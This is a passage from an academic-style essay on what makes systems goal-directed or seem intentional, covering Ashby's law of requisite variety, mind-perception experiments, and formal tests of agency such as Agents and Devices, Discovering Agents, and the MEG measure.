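The disturbances must also be of different kinds. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push in any direction, but it stops at the first obstacle. William James made this point in 1890 by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings move towards a magnet as directly as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if someone puts a card in between, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo will find a way round a wall or climb over it. We have some freedom in how we count kinds of obstacle, and mathematical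 measures of goal-directedness try to reduce that freedom.

The repaired claim resembles an older account of goal-directedness. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel in treating persistence and plasticity as its marks. An entity is persistent if it tends to return to its path after being knocked off, and plastic if it can reach the same path from different starting points. In one of the chapter's examples, polarised light directs a beetle. On the chapter's theory, being directed in this way requires no intentionality. Someone can therefore accept the count of corrected disturbances as a measure of goal-directedness and still deny that a high count gives a system beliefs or desires.

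Cameron (1998) argues in *The Naturalisation of Intentionality and Rationality Using Systems* that agency has the same functional structure as regulation, and he finds it in engine governors, single cells and some aspects of companies. He objects that standard accounts mention desires without explaining where they come from. On his account, evolution has given organisms a structure that makes it appropriate to describe them as having goals, and engineers have done the same for regulators. He also holds that computation is something agents *do*. If so, the amount of computation in a system cannot be what makes it an agent.

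Choosing the right outcome is difficult for all such accounts. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* supports part of the repaired claim, since it argues that a system able to pursue a distant target past many obstacles will behave as though it wants things. However, the system need not want the target itself. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that people wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible, but people wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. A long record of corrected disturbances can thus fit more than one outcome. Ngo similarly objects that the intentional stance works only for someone who already has an idea of the system's likely goals.

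### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The number of disturbances a system can correct depends on how many different things it can do. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose cold weather can lower the temperature of a house by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12. The heater has three settings, which raise the temperature by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The best policy is to use the lowest setting for a drop of 1 to 4 degrees, the middle one for 5 to 8, and the highest for 9 to 12. The house then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too cold, so 3 responses to 12 disturbances still leave 4 possible outcomes.

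No policy can leave fewer than four outcomes. With 3 responses for 12 disturbances, at least one response must handle four or more disturbances. At any one heater setting, different drops in temperature give different outcomes, so those disturbances give at least four outcomes. *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of notes on Ashby's argument, states the general result: the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If we measure variety in bits by taking logarithms to base 2, the division becomes a subtraction. Here 3.58 bits of disturbance minus 1.58 bits of response leaves 2 bits, or 4 outcomes.

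The argument assumes that under any one response, no two disturbances lead to the same outcome. If the house's walls were thick enough that each pair of neighbouring temperature drops outside caused the same drop indoors, the minimum would fall from 4 outcomes to 2. The argument also assumes that the regulator can detect which disturbance has occurred before it responds. A real heater may not be able to, and then there could be more outcomes than the minimum.

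Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected his law to Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a signal. Both results limit what a correcting system can do, whatever it is made of, but neither accounts for the time or computation needed to choose a response. The limit for the heater is the same whether it reads its setting from a printed table or takes a week to calculate it.

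### Wide control with little computation

A system may have many different responses without computing much. The rule for generators takes one subtraction and one multiplication, but its output changes with even a slight change in frequency. A thermostat can only turn the heater on or off, but if it chooses every five minutes, it can produce 4,096 different patterns in an hour, which allows much finer control than a single choice would.

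Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* offers the bacterium as a counterexample to the idea behind Ashby's law, that only variety can overcome variety. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet it manages to find food and avoid poison in a complicated environment. This damages the law less than it seems to, because the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes, and that assumption does not hold here. The bacterium makes its choice repeatedly, as the thermostat does, and many different paths lead somewhere good enough.

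The slime mould *Physarum* shows how simple local rules can add up. Placed in a maze, this single-celled organism spreads through the passages, withdraws from dead ends, and ends up as a tube along the shortest route to the food. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives a control theorist's sketch of how it works. Each segment of the tube has a target amount of protoplasm, the material that flows through it. If *x* is the actual amount in a segment, then

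rate of change of *x* = *α*(target − *x*) + *β*(sum of the neighbours' differences from *x*)

The first term corrects the segment's own error, and the second spreads protoplasm between neighbouring segments. If *β* is zero, the segments regulate themselves independently, like thermostats in separate houses, but if it is positive, a shortage in one segment draws on the others. The equation omits the way the organism strengthens successful routes, but it shows how small the difference can be between a collection of regulators and a single one.

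Hallgren reports that researchers disagree about whether the slime mould is an agent. A control theorist, who requires only a target and feedback for agency, will call it an agent in a minimal sense, while a cognitive scientist may not, because it has no memory system and does not represent its goal. The amount of protoplasm under control does not settle this disagreement.

Regulators do not need a complete model of what they regulate. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* notes that Ashby discussed systems that people must regulate even though they are too large for anyone to specify fully. Generators on a power grid, for example, respond to a fall in frequency without any information about which station has failed.

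Simple feedback is not enough when the signal comes too late. A town that starts building a reservoir only when the taps run dry will not have water during the drought. It has to predict the drought, and prediction usually requires a model and some computation. Even on the grid, operators decide a day ahead which power stations to run, which is a much harder problem than holding the frequency steady.

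Control can also be hard on a very small scale, and a system with two parts can be harder to regulate than a continental grid. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen described a problem with only two controllers. The first to act has accurate information but is penalized for acting, while the second can act without penalty but has noisy information. Together they have to keep both the final error and the total penalty low. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1986 that a version of the problem with a finite number of possible values is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as that number grows.

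These cases support a limited version of the claim. A system can correct many kinds of disturbance with little computation if it can detect the problem with one measurement and the same response helps in every case. If the right response depends on a long chain of future events, as it does in chess, the system must either compute a lot or have a very large table of responses that someone else prepared. Many of the systems that correct the widest variety of disturbances will therefore also compute a lot, and it will be hard to tell which of these traits makes them look intentional.

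### The size of a goal

The biologist Michael Levin measures agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. In "The Computational Boundary of a 'Self'" (2019), he introduced the *cognitive light cone*, the limit in space and time of the events a system can try to bring about. He borrowed the name from physics, where a light cone contains the events a signal from a given point could reach. A tick has a small cone, and a dog has a larger one, but the dog cannot care about what will happen in the next town a few weeks from now. Humans can work for results on the other side of the world or after their own deaths.

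Levin's cone depends on what a system is trying to achieve, not on how far it can see or throw things, so a telescope does not by itself enlarge an astronomer's cone. He uses the same idea to explain cancer. Healthy cells exchange electrical and chemical signals and together maintain an organ, a far larger goal than any cell could pursue alone. When a cell loses this contact, its goals may shrink to its own survival and growth, and it then treats the rest of the body as part of its environment. Thermostats in separate houses also lack this contact, but they never shared a larger goal.

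The cone cannot test whether a system has goals, because we need to know its goals before we can draw the cone. It also gives little support to the idea that computation is irrelevant, since pursuing a distant outcome normally requires some representation of it. Sims proposes a continuum of intentionality on which reach in time and complexity of representation cannot vary independently, because he measures one by the other. The continuum runs from biochemical processes that prepare simple organisms for conditions about to occur to concepts that a person can use to think about things that are not present.

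For Ngo, reach is only one of six abilities that make a system goal-directed:

- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects at large distances and over long periods.
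- *Coherence*: its parts work together to carry out the plan that it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

Each ability comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it routes drivers around traffic jams. An advanced physics model might predict the world very well without representing itself, and it would then lack self-awareness in Ngo's sense. Ngo does not claim that the list is complete or precise.

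Ngo's scale differs from the grid regulator's reach. The regulator affects a continent, but it doesn't compare plans by their effects on distant places. The repaired claim concerns coherence and flexibility more than scale. Scale matters to Ngo because only agents with large enough goals have much to gain from acquiring power and resources. He also points out that AI developers train their systems in small environments, so large goals would have to arise by generalisation from smaller ones. More computation does not automatically produce them. *Chess bots do not have goals* makes the related point that a program trained only on chess would waste any capacity it spent on the wider world.

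### Efficacy without intentionality

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions of agency and rejects the idea that it can be reduced to a single scale. *Goal-directedness* in the minimal sense means seeking certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them against disturbance. *Autonomy* is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without going through anyone else. *Planning* requires having learned that some outcomes are useful steps towards others. *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons.

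Efficacy is the dimension closest to span of control, and Dung separates it from both goals and reasons. He imagines a robot that chooses its movements at random. It can act on the world without help, but he does not count it as an agent because it has no goals. A system with goals can also have high efficacy without intentionality. For Dung, having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them is enough for intentionality, though he leaves open whether there are other ways to have it. The grid regulator has nothing like this. It corrects disturbances over a huge area, so it has at least minimal goal-directedness, but on his account the repaired claim cannot establish more than that.

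On Dung's account, a language model's efficacy can increase without any change inside the model. Dung says that a model that only produces text has no efficacy, because a person has to do something with the text before it affects anything else. If engineers let the same model send emails and run programs, it can affect the world directly. An observer may then find it much more natural to say that the model wants something, but the increase in efficacy alone gives it no new ability to reflect on reasons.

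People with locked-in syndrome are evidence against the span-of-control claim. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only with their eyes. Dung says they lack efficacy but score high on the other four dimensions. A defender of the claim can reply that acting through other people is still control. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor with the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking one eye as an assistant recited the alphabet. A company also acts entirely through other people, and people don't usually think that reduces its span of control.

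But some patients cannot even blink to communicate. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman who appeared to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. A scanner showed brain activity similar to that of healthy volunteers following the same instructions. The researchers took this as evidence that she had understood and decided to cooperate, although some critics thought the words might have triggered the activity automatically. If the researchers were right, she was acting on her intentions even though she controlled nothing that anyone at her bedside could see.

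## What makes people see intention

People at that patient's bedside saw no sign that she intended anything. Psychologists have more often studied cases where people see intention in things that have none. If the span-of-control claim is right, observers should see more intention in a system that controls more, but the experiments have mostly tested other cues.

### Shapes that chase and hide

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 women students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described living things, usually people, and 19 of the students told a connected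 story.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and then questioned them. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house because it was afraid or wanted protection. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

The shapes were pieces of cardboard that someone moved a little between exposures, so they controlled and computed nothing. But they appear to control something, because the large triangle seems to follow the disc into each corner, as if correcting for the disc's movements. The film therefore fits the repaired claim that a system looks intentional when it overcomes many kinds of disturbance to reach one outcome. It doesn't test that claim, because Heider and Simmel had no comparison film in which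 the shapes moved just as much without appearing to respond to one another.

### Infants and the shortest path

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then removed the barrier. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. These infants looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it went straight to the large circle, although they had never seen it go straight. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference.

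The first group apparently expected the circle to take the most efficient path to its goal. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, discusses a rival proposal that infants rely on cues in the motion itself, such as a thing starting to move without a push. That cue alone can't explain this result, since the circle moved by itself in both groups.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants can take the intentional stance. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which draws on similar evidence from nine-month-olds, interprets the findings more cautiously. We can say that a chicken crossed the road to get to the other side, or because it *wanted* to be on the other side. Only the second explanation mentions a state of mind, and infants may understand the circle's movements in the first way. If so, the infants in the experiment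 are seeing goals, and seeing beliefs and desires comes later.

### Moving at human speed

People also respond to cues that have little to do with goals. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner proposed that things seem to have more of a mind when they move at about human speed. In their first study, 240 people rated animals, plants and a rock for speed and for how much of a mind each seemed to have. The closer something's speed was to a human's, the more of a mind people thought it had. Among the 17 non-human animals, brain weight did not predict the ratings. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether observers respond to computation, but brain weight is a crude measure of computation and 17 species is a small sample.

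The next two studies varied the speed directly. In one, 63 students watched films of robots, toys and moving shapes. In the other, 49 watched people walking down a street at about half normal speed, at normal speed, or 50% faster than normal. In both studies, ratings were highest at the speed closest to normal human movement.

The last study is the most useful here because everyone rated the same thing, a purple blob that oozed down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. Each of 94 students saw one version, in which the people in the background moved at the blob's speed, at about a third of that speed, or at more than three times that speed. Students rated the blob as more conscious, intelligent, thoughtful and intentional when the people matched its speed. The effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, and was barely statistically significant.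 If it is real, people can see more intention in a system even when its reach and behaviour stay the same.

Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, offer a less interesting explanation of the bias. They found that people attribute more good qualities and fewer bad ones to those who move at average speed, so the ratings may reflect a favourable impression rather than the perception of a mind. This is a serious problem for the study of walkers, where three of the four ratings were for how competent, intelligent and smart the walkers seemed. It is less of a problem for the blob, because calling a blob's behaviour intentional expresses little approval of it.

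### Unpredictable gadgets

*Causes and consequences of mind perception*, a 2010 review, argues that people turn to mental states to explain things that act independently. It gives the example of a car, which seems mindless when it responds to the pedals but may seem to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward during braking. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the idea in six studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*.

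Waytz and colleagues first surveyed 49 students and found that those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation was 0.34 among 63 others, who rated whether their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires. Since people with faulty computers may differ in other ways, the researchers then gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets and varied only how predictable each one was. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that can run away or jump on its owner when the owner presses snooze. Some participants read that the owner could program which it did, and others that it might do either. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the unpredictable gadgets 2.02 on average for having a mind, intentions, emotions and so on, and the predictable ones 1.69.

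Participants may have meant this only as a figure of speech. To find out, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 volunteers as they rated the gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that people also use to think about other people's minds. Because that area is also involved in other tasks, such as processing rewards, the scans make it more plausible that participants meant it literally but don't prove it.

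In another study, 55 museum visitors put ten yes-or-no questions to a computer that they thought was running a robot called Asimo. The computer gave its answers in random order, regardless of the questions. Depending on the visitor's group, five, eight or two of the ten answers were "yes". Asimo's average rating for having a mind was 1.87 out of 5 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when most were "yes" and 1.26 when most were "no". In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the evenly split and mostly "no" groups was statistically significant. All the ratings were low, so few visitors can have been convinced that Asimo had a mind.

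Waytz and colleagues changed how intentional Asimo looked without changing its reach or its complexity. In every version, it could affect only one word on a screen, and choosing that word took the same amount of computation. Clocky's reach also stayed the same, since it could do the same two things in the same bedroom, but its owner's control changed. Waytz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had no control over moving marbles likewise used more language of intention about them than people who had control.

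These findings need not conflict with the infants' preference for efficient movement. An efficient agent's destination is easy to predict, but its path can change whenever someone moves the barrier. A person who doesn't know what a thing will do next has a reason to look for a goal that would explain its behaviour. The last two studies by Waytz and colleagues support this. People anthropomorphised something more when they had an incentive to predict its behaviour accurately, and anthropomorphising it made it seem more predictable and understandable.

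However, Asimo only seemed to make sense. Describing it by its beliefs and goals became more natural but remained useless, because nobody could have predicted its next answer by working out what it believed.

### Agency and experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) used 2,399 online surveys to test whether people treat "having a mind" as a single quantity. The surveys covered 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God. Most surveys asked respondents to compare two characters at a time on one of 18 mental capacities, for example whether a five-year-old girl is more able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

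The ratings varied along two dimensions. *Experience* (capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and consciousness) accounted for 88 per cent of the variation, and *agency* (capacities such as self-control, memory, planning and thought) for 8 per cent. God scored high on agency and low on experience, so people do not think that something must feel in order to plan. This result does not help separate reach from problem-solving ability, because God is supposed to both control and know everything.

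Desire belonged with experience rather than agency. This is a problem for treating the agency score as a measure of intentional agency, which requires desires as well as plans. The result may depend on what respondents took "desire" to mean, since a company can want to enter a market without longing for it.

### Companies that intend but do not feel

In experiments published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation from 1 (sounds weird) to 7 (sounds natural). Sentences in which Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or decided something averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences in which it felt pain, experienced joy or vividly imagined a purple square, among others, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. In a further experiment, people gave 6.1 to the sentence that Acme regrets its recent decision but only 2.8 to the sentence that it is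 feeling regret. Sytsma and Machery describe these results in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*.

Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and do not apply it to companies. Sytsma and Machery repeated the main experiment with 51 students and found a similar pattern, with averages of 5.6 to 6.5 for the first kind of sentence and 1.6 to 4.0 for the second. Bryce Huebner and colleagues also found the effect in Hong Kong, although people there distinguished less sharply between companies and individuals than Americans did.

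Sytsma and Machery accept the pattern but not the explanation. People may refuse to call a company joyful because it can't smile, laugh or cry as joyful people do. Sytsma and Machery asked another 22 students about Acme's behaviour. Suing a competitor and building a factory sounded natural, while eating a burrito and walking the dog did not, and the gap was about as large as for the mental states. Knobe and Prinz had tried to show that what matters is what a thing is made of. They described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. People gave 5.6 out of 7 when asked whether it could feel happy or sad, compared with 1.8 for Acme. This doesn't answer the objection, because a chair that complains behaves like one individual.

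The sentences about regret and being upset have a simpler flaw. Acme "is upset about the court's recent ruling" in one version and "is feeling upset" in the other, so the versions differ in more than the word "feeling".

People readily say that companies intend and want things, and none of these criticisms affects that finding. These judgements depend partly on whether the results are good or bad. Knobe had found that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful, and in *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) found the same for the side effects of group actions. When a company's price cut ruins a competitor, people may therefore be quick to say the company intended this, even if they have no other evidence of its aims.

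### Attributions to a language model

People make similar distinctions when they think about AI. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people rated a language model's capacity for consciousness and various other mental states. They then made decisions they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more. Those who attributed more experience to the model, such as emotions, tended to follow its advice less.

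People can therefore treat a language model, like a company, as a capable reasoner without treating it as something that feels. The researchers did not vary what the model could do, so the study doesn't show which of its features led people to these opinions.

### Testing for reach

None of these experiments varied a system's span of control while holding its complexity fixed. The experiments on efficient movement and chasing concern how a thing responds to obstacles, so they bear on the repaired claim, but only for a few obstacles over a short distance. The experiments on speed and unpredictability kept reach the same. The studies of companies come closest, but nobody tested whether "Acme wants to change its image" sounds more natural when Acme is a multinational than when it is a corner shop.

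Having an effect is even less likely to make something seem intentional. *Lost in the crowd* (2013) notes that seeing something as having a mind is related to, but distinct from, seeing it as a cause, and that in some situations people see a mind in something they don't see as a cause.

Dung's example of a language model that gains the ability to send emails could be turned into a test. One group would read that a person sends the model's emails, and another that the model sends the same emails itself. If the second group sees more intention, the model's computation cannot be the reason, because it is the same in both versions. Both versions would also have to seem equally predictable. Otherwise the result might come from the observers' own lack of control, as it did with Clocky. The same problem arises outside the laboratory, since the people watching a system with a lot of control usually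 cannot control it.

### Why seeing intention does not settle the matter

If people in the test saw more intention in systems with a wider reach, this would support the claim about apparent intentionality, but it would not show that those systems have beliefs or desires.

Perceiving a mind in something is not enough to give it one. Changing the speed of the joggers behind the blob, for example, did not make the blob any more capable of thought. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) might disagree, since they argue that other minds are ultimately inaccessible and that their existence is therefore "a matter of perception", but that conclusion doesn't follow from our being uncertain whether something has a mind.

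Agency doesn't depend on these ratings under Dennett's test either, because Asimo's visitors hadn't successfully predicted its behavior. The ratings also don't measure the internal states that matter to realists.

Observers' judgements would be better evidence if they agreed with an independent test of agency. But anyone watching Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon would probably say it was pecking to get food, and it took an experiment to cast doubt on this.

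## Mathematical tests for goals

A calculation could also serve as an independent test of agency, unaffected by a system's speed or an observer's frustration. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into such a calculation. Researchers can also use these formulas to check whether a system scores higher because it controls more or because it computes more.

### Agents and devices

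Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. A *device* description says directly what the system does in response to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and says that the system mostly does whatever best achieves it. Orseau and colleagues treat the two as equally likely at the start and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

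probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent descriptions considered, and *D* is the same average over the device descriptions. The averages can give less weight to longer descriptions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital robot passes five forks in the corridors and takes the shortest route to its charger. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of four equally likely places and takes the best turn nine times out of ten. If it wants the charger, the probability of these five turns is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The turns would be very unlikely if it wanted to go anywhere else, so *A* is about 0.59 divided by 4, or 0.15. If the robot is a device, it follows a table that pairs each kind of fork with a turn. If the forks all look different, there are 32 possible tables and only one produces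 these turns, so *D* is 1/32, or 0.03. The probability that the robot is an agent is then 83 per cent.

Now suppose that the forks all look the same and the charger is at the end of five left turns. There are only two possible tables, "always left" and "always right", so *D* is 0.5 and the probability falls to 23 per cent. The robot still reaches the charger, but a very simple mechanism would now explain how.

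With ten forks instead of five, the probability rises to 99 per cent if they all look different and falls to 15 per cent if they all look the same. This gives some support to the repaired claim about span of control, which counts how many kinds of disturbance a system overcomes, not how often it overcomes the same one.

In an informal discussion, Orseau and colleagues call the thermostat a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They contrast it with AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that can choose a move from the current position without searching ahead. The network only reacts to its input, as a thermostat does, but it plays Go at a high level. Describing it as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.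 They conclude that there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a system even if it is entirely reactive.

One test calculated the odds that a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons was an agent or a device. An agent would want to reach one of the balloons, while a device would choose each move based on its previous move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. They rose to about 98,000 to one when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The less efficient journey gave stronger evidence of agency because it was longer and the balloon was harder to reach.

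Some of the results depended on which goals the researchers had allowed. The triangle counted as a device when it followed the walls, although someone might say it wanted to avoid them. Avoiding walls was not one of the four possible goals, so the test could only show that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. On another journey, the triangle started towards one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if agents could change their goals, but a device description fitted better if they couldn't. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92 per cent probability of being a device, because the test's only categories were agent and device.

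These differences depend on how well a short list of goals predicts the triangle's behaviour compared with a table of responses. The triangle's span of control can't explain them, because it controlled only its own position on every journey. The amount of computation inside it can't explain them either, because the experimenters could dictate its moves. By this test, Block's conversation machine would probably count as an agent, since its table is enormous and its apparent goals are simple.

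In one version of the test, however, computation does matter. If only the length of a description counts, a device description need not be much longer than the agent description, because it can include the instruction "work out the best move for this goal". Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also penalising device descriptions that take a long time to compute. A system whose behaviour takes a lot of computation to reproduce would then look more like an agent, contrary to the claim that computation makes no difference to apparent intentionality. They point out that the penalty could make everything look like an agent, and suggest compensating with a larger penalty on complicated goals.

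### Reading a system as rational

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start with complete information about how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. They then imagine an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and produces a success signal that the system cannot detect. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, and success represents what it wants. Since beliefs can be false, the environment does not have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

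An observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other way of behaving would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once. If *π* is the system's behaviour and *ε* is the imagined environment, the condition is

P(at least one success, given *π* and *ε*) ≥ P(at least one success, given *π*′ and *ε*) for every alternative *π*′

Many environments can meet this condition for the same system. For example, suppose a toy robot turns left at a red light and right at a green one. It may turn left at red because it believes there is food on the left and wants food, or because it believes there is an electric shock on the right and wants to avoid shocks. An observer who sees only how the robot responds to lights can't tell which explanation is correct, because different goals can produce the same behavior when paired with different beliefs.

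An observer can also trivially interpret any system that doesn't behave randomly as believing that it will lose any chance of success the moment it deviates from its actual behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that every such system is the unique best performer in at least one imagined environment. A system that behaves partly at random can't be the *unique* best performer, because its behaviour is a mixture of fixed behaviours that would do just as well.

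McGregor and colleagues also show how attributed beliefs should change over time. Suppose a sailor adrift sends a distress call that has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a rescue, and she can't hear any reply. If help is coming, nothing else she does matters, so she should behave as though nobody heard the call. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a reading fits a system now, it will still fit later, provided that the observer updates the attributed beliefs on what the system has sensed and done, and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. On this reading, the sailor acts on the belief that her call failed, although it probably didn't. They also show how to construct a second reading that predicts the same behaviour but needs only ordinary updating, in which success can happen only once. The sailor then believes that help is probably on its way, and that being rescued twice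 is worth no more than being rescued once.

The condition does not depend on span or computation, so a power grid and a lamp that is always on can both meet it. In related work, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also consider a machine's internal states. They observe that even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which it acts, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation and have no effect on the real environment.

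McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. Their framework identifies which readings are consistent with a system's behaviour, but not which of them are natural or useful. They suspect that the answer may involve limits on memory and other resources, though such limits create other difficulties. For example, an agent without memory can sometimes do best by choosing at random, and then the rule for updating its beliefs may no longer work.

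### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not move or change if the pipe were wider. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' approach could misclassify this rock as an agent because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that comparing the lengths of descriptions does not help when a system has only a few possible behaviours, since every description is already short. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions influenced the world differently.

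Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse goes the way it intends with a probability of only 0.25. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has learnt about the ice should try to go left. If it does, its choice of direction depends on what that choice brings about, and Kenton and colleagues classify the choice as a decision.

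A further experiment tests the purpose of the decision by making the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to getting the cheese.

The same method can help distinguish an aim from a side effect. A company's price cut may ruin a competitor, but if the company would have made the same cut even if it did the competitor no harm, ruining the competitor was not a reason for the cut. Researchers used a similar method in the rat experiments when they changed the value of the food and checked whether the rats still pressed the lever.

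A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to its environment, but the trained program usually doesn't, because its policy no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

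Neither span nor computation is enough to meet this standard. The grid's generators fail because they would keep following their rule even if raising their output lowered the grid's frequency, which would make every fall in frequency worse. AlphaGo's policy network would also fail once its training had ended, although Orseau and colleagues considered it a clear case of agency. A rat controls far less than the grid and can't play Go, but it can pass if it has not yet formed a habit.

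The method sometimes miscounts agents. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a model of a person and a robot assistant who shared a goal, it attributed all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as an error and hope to correct it in future work.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the method of Kenton and colleagues can give different verdicts on the same mouse depending on how the researcher labels the variables. They also want a matter of degree, not a yes or no. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It compares how well someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with how well they can predict them by assuming that it chooses at random:

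MEG = maximum over *q* of the average of Σ [log *q*(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

The sum covers all the system's decisions, and *n* is the number of options in each. Each *q* is a prediction of how a system with that goal would behave at some level of competence. To avoid unnecessary assumptions, *q* is as random as it can be at that level. For a single decision, this makes the predicted probability of an option proportional to *e* raised to the power *β* × (the option's expected value). When *β* is zero the system chooses at random, and as *β* grows it picks the best option more reliably.

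Take a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 80 per cent, which requires *β* to be log 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random prediction would give log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. It would score 0.69 if it always went to the cheese and zero if it went there half the time. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

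MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score can't exceed the sum of log *n* over all the decisions, so the maximum rises with the number of choices a system makes and the number of options it has. The table gives rough maximums, assuming a chess program makes 40 moves in a game, choosing from 35 legal moves each time, and a thermostat decides once a minute whether to heat.

| System | Decisions | Options in each | Maximum score |
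|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse that moves once | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| A person who enters a four-digit code | 4 | 10 | 9.2 |
| A chess program in one game | 40 | 35 | 142 |
| A thermostat in one day | 1,440 | 2 | 998 |
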